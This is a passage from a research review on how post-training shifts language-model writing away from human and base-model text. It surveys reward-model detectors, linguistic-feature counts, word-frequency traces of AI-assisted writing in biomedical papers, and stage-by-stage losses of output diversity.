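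$$r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{instruct}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{instruct}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}$$

L is the number of tokens in the text. If the instruction-tuned model assigns each token of a 200-token text a probability 10% higher than the base model does, the score is 200 × ln(1.1), or about 19. If each probability is 10% lower, the score is about −21. Across the four genres, the AUROC was 98.0% with a pair of small Llama 3.2 models, 84.7% with a pair from Gemma 2 and 76.2% with a pair from Qwen2.5.

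The word "reward" is misleading here because the ratio measures how much more probable post-training made a text. For any two such models, the ratio recovers a reward function for which the second would be the ideal result of training that starts from the first, but that function need not match anything people want. If a developer fine-tuned a base model on pirate dialogue, for example, pirate dialogue would get the highest implicit reward. The ratio also combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and anything else the developer did.

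The results fit this interpretation better than the idea that the score measures quality. The score is computed without the prompt, so an answer gets the same score whether or not it addresses the question. The score is also a sum over tokens, so the best cutoff between human and model texts changes roughly linearly with length. Larger models had no advantage, although they should be better judges of a scientific abstract. The 1-billion-parameter pair slightly outperformed the 3-billion pair, and an 8-billion pair from the earlier Llama 3.1 reached only 90.5%. The Llama pair did best on texts from Llama 2, and the Gemma pair did best on texts from PaLM 2, another Google model, which suggests that the results depend partly on whether the scoring and generating models are related.

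On RAID, another benchmark, Liu and colleagues compared texts from base models and their chat versions. With the small Llama pair as the detector, the AUROC was 62.3% for the base version of Mistral and 99.4% for the chat version. It rose from 57.6% to 92.4% for MPT, another open model, but only from 87.1% to 92.1% for Cohere's models. Post-training evidently gives text from different developers' models some of the same features, since the Llama pair also detects GPT-4's text with an AUROC of 99.3%. Detecting these features doesn't require a reward, though, since using only the probability of a text gave a similar increase for Mistral, from 69.8% to 97.8%.

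### Length, format and hedging

Reward models can favor a text for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant reward model and four newer ones on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they prepared a correct solution of about 170 words, a wrong one of about 184 and a correct one padded to about 477. The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance at choosing between the two shorter solutions. When the padded solution replaced the short correct one, the model picked the correct solution at a high rate, so it was responding to length.

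On a broader collection of responses, the correlation between the reward model's scores and length was 0.61. Fein and colleagues then found the average difference between the model's internal activations for padded and concise solutions, and subtracted that direction before scoring. The correlation fell to 0.07. Applying the same correction to Lee and colleagues' texts would show how much of their gap comes from length.

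Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Several newer reward models penalized padding because their developers had curated the training data against verbosity. One of them, a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1, still tended to score model texts higher in Liu and colleagues' four-genre test, with an AUROC of 71.3%. DetectRL also sorts some texts into narrow length bands. When cutoffs set on one band were applied to others, the OpenAssistant model reached average F1 scores of 73% and 80%. F1 combines the share of model texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are model-written. Calling every text model-written would score 67% if half of them were, so the signal that remains with length roughly fixed is modest.

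Format is another possible source of the gap. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that can raise a score, and chatbots use all of them freely. Some of that extra score may be justified. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. Their choices were fairly close for structure, such as lists, with a mismatch of about 15%. Reward models' preference for jargon and vague statements differed more from people's. Formatting should matter less for news articles and stories in plain prose than for chatbot answers with headings and lists.

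Reward models also penalize expressions of doubt. When the correct answer to a question began with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", the accuracy of Fein and colleagues' five reward models dropped by an average of 22.6%. A person's honest but tentative answer to a forum question may therefore score lower than a chatbot's confident answer, even if the chatbot is wrong.

It is less clear whether reward models favor texts because they sound like a familiar chatbot. In the same study, responses that were unusually typical of one language model scored slightly higher or lower, with an average correlation of about 0.1 and values of 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. But every response in that test came from a language model, so the test does not show whether reward models score chatbot text above human writing.

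### What the human texts were

The comparison can be uneven. In one pair of news passages, the human text reports on a disciplinary hearing for a teacher accused of hitting a student, and breaks off mid-sentence. Claude 3 Opus's version starts with the same few words and invents the rest, including witnesses and an internal investigation. Its first sentence is garbled, and the student changes from "she" to "he". But it ends with a complete sentence, and the fine-tuned detector gave it 4.04, compared with −1.70 for the real article. Lee and colleagues print these scores only for the fine-tuned version, but the original reward model scored the same kinds of passages. Training on complete replies could easily lead a reward model to give fragments lower scores.

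Cut-off endings cannot explain the gap for stories, because most DetectRL texts are complete and the OpenAssistant model still reached 95.5% on DetectRL's stories. They may explain some of the gap for news, where the model reached only 59.4%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tests also used different chatbots.

The gap on stories may be due more to content. In another printed example, the human story mentions a friend who stabbed his whole family and killed himself, while GPT-4 Turbo's version ends with the lesson that everyone has light and dark in them. The OpenAssistant model's training data include Anthropic's comparisons of assistant responses, which favor helpful and harmless responses. A reward model trained this way might well score a violent story lower for its violence, when a reader of fiction would not.

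Many human texts in these datasets, such as news articles and scientific abstracts, were also not written as replies, so a reward model trained on conversations may give them low scores. In the PubMed data, by contrast, people and chatbots answered the same questions, and the gap was smaller than for essays and stories. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because developers do more preference training on common kinds of text than on expert material. The closer match between the human and chatbot tasks could also explain it, as could the skill of the people answering, and the data are not enough to separate these explanations. However, Reddit stories also respond to a prompt, and they show the largest gap.

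Answers that people write for a chatbot developer would be a closer match. Some researchers propose training a model to match the reward that such demonstrations earn instead of maximizing reward. Lee and colleagues had human and ChatGPT answers to the same everyday questions, but they used them to train the detector. For that dataset, they report only the fine-tuned version's detection score, which was 99.9%.

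The OpenAssistant model's scores for human writing may also be extrapolations. Lee and colleagues name two datasets used to train it, Anthropic's comparisons and a synthetic set of instructions and responses. Neither was designed to compare human writing with chatbot output.

Such extrapolation looks least reliable in creative writing, where the gap is largest. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of texts that differed in style and appeal but not in objective quality. Standard reward models agreed with human preferences 52.7% of the time, barely above chance. Accuracy ranged from 18% to 92% across all the models and genres tested.

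Training reward models on human stories makes them better at predicting readers' preferences. *LitBench* (2025) collected nearly 44,000 pairs of Reddit stories with readers' preferences, and reward models trained on them agreed with readers on 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose language model tested. Scores from such a reward model would be more credible evidence of whether GPT-4's stories are better than those on Reddit.

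### Expert writers and newer models

The results reverse when the human texts come from accomplished writers. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* used 280 paragraphs of *New Yorker* fiction by authors such as Alice Munro and Annie Ernaux. A language model summarized each paragraph, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote new versions from the summary, in the author's style and at a set length. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, which had not been trained for this task, scored the original paragraph higher in 90.3% of pairs.

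This is strong evidence that reward models don't always rank chatbots above people, but weaker evidence that they recognize fine writing. When the same reward model compared original paragraphs by well-known authors with imitations by creative writing students, it chose the original only 34% of the time. Results also depend on the automatic judge, since GPT-4o picked the author in only 7.5% of the *New Yorker* pairs. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* found the same preference for AI text, though its human readers rated AI and human stories about equally.

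*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* trained a reward model to judge writing, and it scored passages by award-winning authors and students above the outputs of language models released in 2025. The training data included chatbot drafts and experts' edits of them, to which the paper added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each labeled 10 out of 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, labeled 7.5. On short prompts, other passages by award-winning authors had a median score of 8.9, while the language models' medians ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With detailed prompts, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 7, and students working from the same details reached 8.6.

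These scores have the same flaw as the fine-tuned detector's, in reverse. One reward model was trained on labels that ranked ChatGPT's writing above people's, and the other on labels that ranked celebrated authors highest, so neither model's scores can show which writing people prefer. The second model generalized to new passages, but some of these may come from the same five authors whose work supplied its top-rated examples.

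Liu and colleagues also tested the detection of newer chatbots' texts on specialized subjects. The implicit reward detected texts from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o3-mini with AUROCs of 97 to 99%, and the fine-tuned OpenAssistant detector reached 96 to almost 100%. However, the test did not include a reward model trained only on preferences. None of these studies uses such a reward model to compare expert answers with those of a 2025 or 2026 chatbot on the same questions, the comparison that would matter most for current systems.

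## How human, base-model and post-trained text differ

Researchers can count the words, phrases and grammatical forms in texts, as well as score the texts with a reward model. The counts are most informative when a person, a base model and its post-trained version all continue the same text. If the base model's continuation resembles the person's and the post-trained model's does not, post-training is the likely cause of the difference, because the base model's text is also machine-generated.

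### One opening, three continuations

To compare base and post-trained models, Anand and colleagues took 100 human texts from each of five genres: scientific abstracts, Reddit stories, opinion pieces from the blogging site Medium, student essays, and news articles. They cut each text after 75 to 100 tokens and kept the rest as the human continuation. The model pairs included Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

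Their first measure, overlap density, uses a searchable index of about 600 billion tokens of public text, mostly from before 2023. For each word of a continuation, a program finds the longest run of words that starts there and also appears, in the same order, somewhere in the index. Overlap density is the average length of these runs:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i$$

N is the number of words in the continuation, and ℓᵢ is the length of the run that starts at word i. A score of 5 means that, from an average starting point, the next five words have appeared together before and the sixth breaks the match.

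| Genre | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| News | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| Student essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The order is the same in every genre. It also holds for a stricter measure, the share of words in matching runs of at least ten words. In news, that share is 55% for human text, 25% for base-model text and 12% for post-trained text.

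The gap between people and base models is partly an artifact of the index, which includes the Reddit archive, the essay site and the collection of scientific papers that the human texts came from. Some human continuations match because the index contains the same text. The index covers the opinion pieces less directly, and on those the human score is only 1.3 above the post-trained models' score. Post-training accounts for about a quarter of that gap, and the rest is the gap between people and base models. Base models may also have an advantage, since they could have memorized phrases from these texts during training.

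The second measure is how often AI-text detectors flag a continuation as machine-written. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' outputs and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Anand and colleagues had filtered out base-model outputs that broke down into repetition or nonsense, so garbled text does not explain the low rates. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, whether a person or an AI had written the opening.

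These rates don't show that base models write like people. Anand and colleagues suggest that detectors rely partly on traces of post-training, and a detector that has learned to spot chatbot prose could easily miss any peculiarities of base-model text. Detector accuracy also varies by genre. Pangram distinguished post-trained from human text with at least 98% accuracy in four genres, but only 60% in scientific abstracts. A low detection rate also doesn't mean the writing is good. When a Claude model compared continuations for fluency, it chose the post-trained model's over the base model's about 94% of the time.

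A more serious problem is that the two models in each pair received different prompts. The base model got the raw opening, in some genres after a line such as "The following is a short story." The post-trained model got a chat message that described the piece and asked it to begin with the same words. A request for an academic essay may itself bring out an assistant's style. As a control, Anand and colleagues gave both models in three pairs the same raw text. The post-trained model's detection rate was still higher, by 89.9 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 50.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B. The average gap on Pangram in the main test was 89 points, so the chat format may explain more than half of the gap for Qwen but almost none for Gemma. This control is also imperfect, because raw prompts make post-trained models write worse.

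The style has a fairly simple internal basis in many models. The average difference between a post-trained model's activations and its base model's gives a single direction. Removing that direction from the post-trained model's activations sharply lowered Pangram's detection rate for most of the 11 models tested.

### Grammar and vocabulary

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) looked for specific differences between human and model text, which a detector's verdict does not identify. They counted 66 linguistic features, such as passives, hedges and types of clause, that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how genres differ. The team gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each of thousands of human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared each result with the next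 500 words of the original.

GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used about twice as many nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") and about half as many passives that leave out who did the action. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 also used more participial clauses and nominalizations than humans did, while the base versions stayed closer to human rates. Although the 70-billion-parameter Llama models are better at most other tasks than the 8-billion ones, they deviated from human style in much the same ways.

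Vocabulary shows the same split. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry", which appeared in 23% of its outputs, 155 times as often. Post-trained models also used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did. The base models' most overused words look more like accidents. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because a single output repeated the name 308 times.

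Base-model text can still be distinguished from human text. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers to separate human text from each model's text using the 66 features. Classifiers that considered combinations of features were typically 93 to 98% accurate. A simpler type, which only adds up the evidence from each feature, did about as well on post-trained models but was only about 75% accurate on the base versions of Llama. The base models evidently use most features at nearly human rates but combine them in ways that people don't.

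Post-training may move some features from one side of the human rate to the other. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* compared news articles with the output of early models that, according to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), had no instruction tuning. The models used more pronouns than journalists and fewer nouns and adjectives. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found the opposite in essays that people wrote with current chatbots. Compared with essays written without chatbots, these had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. The comparison between the two studies is rough because the genres and models differ, but it suggests that post-training does not simply exaggerate the base model's faults.

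Biber grouped features that tend to occur together into six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is or how personally involved the writer sounds. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these dimensions to compare 16 models with a varied collection of British texts. The models again continued the first half of each text. Most wrote text that was denser in information and less personally involved than the human text, with more explicit references that a reader can follow without knowing the situation. They matched people well on narrative style.

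In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style overall. Its average shift was about as large as the difference between the first and second halves of the human texts. When continuing a memoir in which the author reconsiders what "hope" means, the base model kept the same plain voice, while GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that is "brave, grounding, life-giving".

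The prompt also affects style. With ChatGPT's long default instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like newer OpenAI models than like itself when given a one-line request to continue the text. The amount of randomness in sampling had no systematic effect. In Czech, even the best model scored about as far from human style as the worst models did in English, and no base model worked properly. The finding that base models are closer to human style may therefore not hold for smaller languages.

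The benchmark expresses these shifts in standard errors, which shrink as the number of texts grows. A shift of 40 standard errors is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how many individual texts lie outside the human range. With enough texts, even a slight change in average style would reach 40 standard errors.

Post-trained models also differ more from people than base models do on other measures, though not on all of them. Surprisal measures how improbable each token is under a language model, so predictable text has low surprisal. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that instruction tuning significantly widened the surprisal gap between human and model continuations in 18 to 20 of 22 combinations of model family and dataset. The models' own text became more predictable in 18 of them. *Instruction-Tuned Models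 Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared replies in dialogue with an earlier utterance. Base models' replies were already closer in meaning to that utterance than people's replies were. For Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning roughly doubled this gap but slightly narrowed the gap in shared words.

### Ordinary features at unusual rates

All of these features, including participial clauses and words like "tapestry", also appear in human writing. Reinhart and colleagues point out that the overused words would be unremarkable in a novel. They stand out because the models also use them in news reports and academic articles, where people seldom do. Much of the difference is therefore a matter of genre, and a post-trained model's news report may be more unusual compared with other news reports than with English writing in general.

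Some of the overused phrases are plain. In the collections that *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examined, "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the language models' texts and 870 times in the human texts. Overlap density also suggests that the models use ordinary phrases. Even the post-trained models' continuations scored about 5, which means that a typical run of four or five words had already appeared in the index.

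Post-training does not always add em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four in about 8,200 words, and the instruction-tuned version produced none in about 9,200. The sample covers only ten essay topics.

Detectors can nevertheless be nearly certain about a text made only of ordinary parts, because small differences add up. Suppose that one feature, such as the rate of nominalizations, separates human from model text with an AUROC of only 65%. With the same normal distributions as for reward scores, that is a shift of 0.54 standard deviations. With n independent features of this strength, the combined shift is √n times as large:

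$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.54\,\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Ten such features give about 89% accuracy, and thirty give about 98%. Real features are correlated, so it would take more of them to reach the same accuracy. Still, a program that counts all the features together can identify the source almost every time, even when a reader going sentence by sentence could find nothing that a person wouldn't write.

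The separation is sometimes weaker. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a statistical model that used linguistic features to distinguish human scientific text from text written or revised by language models reached an AUROC of only 65%. The language models used more negations and adverbial clauses than human writers, and fewer conjunctions and compounds.

Model text could still combine ordinary features in a way that no human text does. Reinhart and colleagues' results are evidence against this for their 66 features, since a classifier trying to identify whether a text came from a person or one of six models mistook 9.8% of the human texts for a model's. Similarly, *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* describes an earlier study of news writing in which human authors differed more in grammar from one another than each did from any of the models, as if the models were writing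 like an average author. Pangram's near-perfect accuracy outside scientific abstracts suggests that model text falls within a narrower range that few people write in. But 100 human texts per genre are too few to show whether one writer in 10,000 naturally writes that way.

### Traces in published writing

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured how far these habits have spread in published text. They adapted a method used to estimate deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic, which compares the actual number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, they predicted how often each word should appear in 2024 from the trend between 2021 and 2022, then compared that with how often it did appear. Unlike most comparisons, this one does not depend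 on which models and prompts the researchers choose.

In 2024, 454 words appeared in abstracts well above their expected frequency, compared with 190 at the peak of the pandemic in 2021. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "potential", a far more common word, appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. Nearly all the excess words in 2021 were related to the pandemic, like "respiratory" and "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 were style words that could appear in a paper on any subject, and two-thirds of those were verbs. Kobak and colleagues used groups of these words to estimate that language models had helped write at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

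That minimum turned out to be far below the likely total. Let s be the share of abstracts written with a model's help, and let p_human and p_LLM be the shares of unassisted and assisted abstracts that contain a given word. The share of all abstracts with the word is then

$$q = (1-s)\,p_{\text{human}} + s\,p_{\text{LLM}}$$

so the excess, q − p_human, equals s × (p_LLM − p_human). It equals s itself only if every assisted abstract contains the word and no unassisted one does. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, therefore used large sets of marker words, so that nearly every assisted text would contain at least one of them. They then corrected for how often unassisted texts would contain one anyway. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 showed signs of a model's help, at least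 somewhere in the text. The older method still gives lower figures. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) used it and arrived at 15.3% of abstracts in that field for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025.

The change in any single word can be modest. Holzwarth and colleagues expected "these" in 33% of the December 2025 abstracts and found it in 50%. If models helped with 68% of the abstracts, then by the formula, "these" appears in about 58% of assisted abstracts. Nobody could identify an assisted abstract from that word alone, but the change is unmistakable across 100,000 abstracts.

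These estimates assume that, without language models, human vocabulary would have kept following its earlier trend. But some people may have picked up words common in model output, and others now avoid them. Published papers also can't be used to isolate the effect of post-training, because scientists mostly use chatbots and edit the output. Word counts miss model-written text if the author has deleted words like "delve".

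In one respect, the models' influence made papers more like other human writing. Before 2023, the marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries, but by 2025 they were almost as common. An analysis of more than 880,000 texts of various types, summarized in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), likewise found that language models are making writing styles more alike. Whether a text has moved away from human writing therefore depends partly on whose writing it is compared with. Recent biomedical papers are also no longer a safe sample of unassisted human writing, which is a problem for future comparisons.

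### Predicting what people do

Post-training also makes models worse at predicting human behavior. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed and another if it didn't. Given the transcript up to each response, a language model assigns a probability to the key the participant pressed. The higher these probabilities are on average, the better the model predicts people.

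Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every direct comparison, across three model families. Binz and colleagues give the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. It was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. These effects are small. If the scores followed normal distributions, a d of 0.11 would correspond to an AUROC of about 53%. But the gap for instruction-tuned models has grown with each generation of the Qwen family, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period.

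Overconfidence cannot fully explain why post-trained models predict people's choices less well than base models do. If post-trained models only put too much probability on one response when people's responses vary, their most likely answer should still match people's choices as often as it did before post-training. It matched less often. The prompt format doesn't explain the gap either. The main results come from plain transcripts, and putting these into the models' usual chat format made the post-trained models' predictions worse.

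Psych-201 measures behavior, not prose. Reasoning is among the areas with the largest gaps. People make systematic mistakes when they reason, while post-training rewards correct answers. A model that solves a puzzle most participants get wrong will predict them badly, even if its answer is a single keypress with no style. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) comes somewhat closer to measuring language. It asked models and people to list properties of abstract concepts, and the base versions of two small models gave more human-like lists than the instruction-tuned versions. According to the paper, this was not a clean test, because the examples that base models needed to follow the task could influence the answers.

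Not all further training makes a model less like people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model trained further on an earlier, smaller collection of the same kind of transcripts. On experiments it had never seen, it predicted people better than it had before that training. The average effect was 0.28, about two and a half times the size of the loss from instruction tuning.

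## Which training stage causes the shift

SFT, preference optimization or later reinforcement learning could cause a finished chatbot's text to differ from its base model's. Some developers release copies of the model saved after each stage, called checkpoints, and several studies use them to find out when the writing changes.

### Detection after each stage

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) compares the base, SFT, and RLHF (PPO) versions of Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, on two tasks. For question answering, Xu and Zubiaga trained the model on Stack Exchange, a group of websites where people write answers and vote on them. For instruction following, they used existing models from the AlpacaFarm research project. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had written the SFT answers for those models, and other language models had been used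 in place of human labelers.

The table shows the AUROC of two detectors, GPTZero and Fast-DetectGPT, on 100 texts from each version and 100 human texts. Fast-DetectGPT relies on the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text.

| Task and detector | Base | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 68% | 80% | 91% |
| Instructions, GPTZero | 59% | 70% | 81% |
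| Questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 89% | 84% |
| Questions, GPTZero | 71% | 82% | 72% |

On the instruction task, SFT and PPO each made the text easier to detect, by about the same amount. On the Stack Exchange task, detection AUROC fell from 89% to 84% after PPO. With 100 texts in each group, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the rises on the instruction task are probably real, but the fall on the Stack Exchange task could be chance. The paper's general conclusion that RLHF makes text more detectable therefore holds for only one of its two tasks.

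Even there, length may explain much of the effect, because both detectors generally did better on longer texts. Across the whole test, outputs became about three times as long after SFT and longer again after PPO. For example, when asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model answered in six words: "Sandy soil is suitable for cactus." The SFT model wrote 35 words, adding a pH range and some compost. The PPO model wrote 85, repeating most of the SFT answer and then advising twice that the soil should dry out before watering.

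The outputs also became more repetitive. The share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.42 in the base model to 0.24 after SFT and 0.18 after PPO, although this measure tends to fall as texts get longer. The average similarity in meaning between outputs barely changed (0.06, 0.09 and 0.07). Another weakness is that the human texts for the instruction task were experts' answers to biomedical questions, so the detectors were comparing medical prose with model outputs on unrelated topics, such as advice about cactuses.

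Anand and colleagues removed the post-training direction from the activations of newer models, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, at each checkpoint. The table shows by how many percentage points this lowered Pangram's detection rate. A negative number means the rate went up.

| Genre | Tülu 3: SFT | DPO | Final | Olmo 3: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −6.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
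| Stories | 56.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| News | 12.3 | 12.0 | 28.3 | −23.3 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Opinion pieces | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scientific abstracts | 59.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 22.0 | 14.0 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that the removable part of the AI-like style is generally strongest after SFT, and that DPO and later reinforcement learning add effects that depend on the genre. This fits Tülu 3 well, where removing the direction lowered the detection rate by an average of 43 points across the five genres after SFT, 3 after DPO and 6 in the final model. But it does not fit Olmo 3, where removing the direction after SFT raised the detection rate in four of the five genres, and the reductions were larger at later checkpoints.

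The table also measures how easily the style can be removed, which is different from how strong it is. Pangram flagged 99% of the final Tülu model's texts before the removal and 93% afterwards, so removing one direction no longer hid the style. The direction seems to have changed little, since its effects on word choice had cosine similarities above 0.9 across the three Tülu checkpoints. One possible explanation is that SFT creates the style in a simple form and later training spreads it through the network. Comparing the detection rates of the unaltered checkpoints would show more directly when the style appears.

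### Where variety is lost

Post-trained models also tend to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, which is often called mode collapse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reviews earlier studies that attributed this to different training stages. One study of story writing found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO, while another study of creative tasks attributed the collapse to the reward step. A study of reasoning attributed it to SFT, which made a model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

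Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered more than the method. They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics to stories. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed.

Their main measure is semantic diversity. A small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The diversity of K answers with embeddings e₁ to e_K is their average distance:

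$$D = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}\bigl(1-\cos(e_j,e_k)\bigr)$$

D is near 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and near 1 when they have nothing in common. The study also used the Vendi score, which converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For example, a set of four unrelated answers, each repeated four times, would score 4. A third measure, lexical diversity, corrects for length by dividing the number of distinct word sequences by the number expected if the words were drawn at random.

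Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how each stage changed semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
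|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both Think and Instruct, but DPO removed much more in Instruct than in Think. According to Karouzos and colleagues, DPO had little variety left to remove in Think because SFT had already removed most of it, using data from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

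Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model. That checkpoint had kept only 38% of the original diversity, and training on a broader set of answers raised this to 62%. SFT can therefore widen a model's range as well as narrow it, depending on whose answers the model is trained on.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model much. However, the training rewarded things like correct mathematics and working code, so the result is weak evidence about rewards learned from human preferences. The models' variety also came with lower quality. They solved 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

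Most of the lost diversity was in meaning. On story prompts, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the Think model, while lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so the Think model told more similar stories in more varied words. On most tasks, making the Think model answer without writing out its reasoning did not restore the lost diversity, which suggests that the change is in the model itself and not in the format of its answers.

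DPO also seems to make different models more alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared Olmo 3's answers with Tülu 3's answers to the same prompts at each stage. The same kind of embedding distance, measured between the two models, was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of the convergence happened at DPO. Similar preference data may be part of the reason, since both models come from the Allen Institute for AI.

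The models converged in some respects, but their ways of opening and closing answers and their use of headings became distinct during SFT and moved further apart later. Embedding distances miss most of this. In a test with human readers, Qiu and colleagues found that embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of how similar two answers were in meaning, but at only 0.14 with their ratings of similarity in form. The stage-by-stage losses of semantic diversity in Olmo 3 therefore mostly concern what the answers are about rather than their form.

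### Fewer choices at each word

Another way to measure narrowing is to look at the model's probabilities while it writes. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. If H is the entropy (the total uncertainty, in nats) of the model's answers to a prompt and N is their length in tokens, then

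$$B = e^{H/N}$$

A model that always chose among five equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 5. Small differences in branching factor compound with each token. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 5 gives about 95 trillion plausible continuations, and a branching factor of 2 gives about a million.

In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. The reduction was largest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. The same pattern appeared in other models, including OLMo 2. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) used the DPO checkpoint as the finished OLMo 2 model, so its comparison with the base model combines the effects of SFT and DPO.

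When Yang and colleagues gave a base model a few opening words in the style of an assistant, such as "Sure", its branching factor also dropped. They propose that post-training narrows outputs mostly by steering the model onto predictable paths that the base model already contained. This fits the theory of preference optimization as reweighting, but it does not show that preference optimization is the cause. Any training that teaches a model to begin like an assistant, including SFT, could have much the same effect.

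### Why narrowing is not the same as leaving human text

These diversity measures compare a model's answers with one another, with another model's answers, or with its own alternatives at each word. None of them uses human writing, so they don't measure how closely the output resembles it. A model that produced random letters would be extremely diverse, and one that answered every request for a story with the same Chekhov story would have no diversity even though a human wrote every word.

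In theory, the two changes can also occur separately. In the normal-distribution example of an ideal optimum, the average reward rises but the spread of rewards stays the same.

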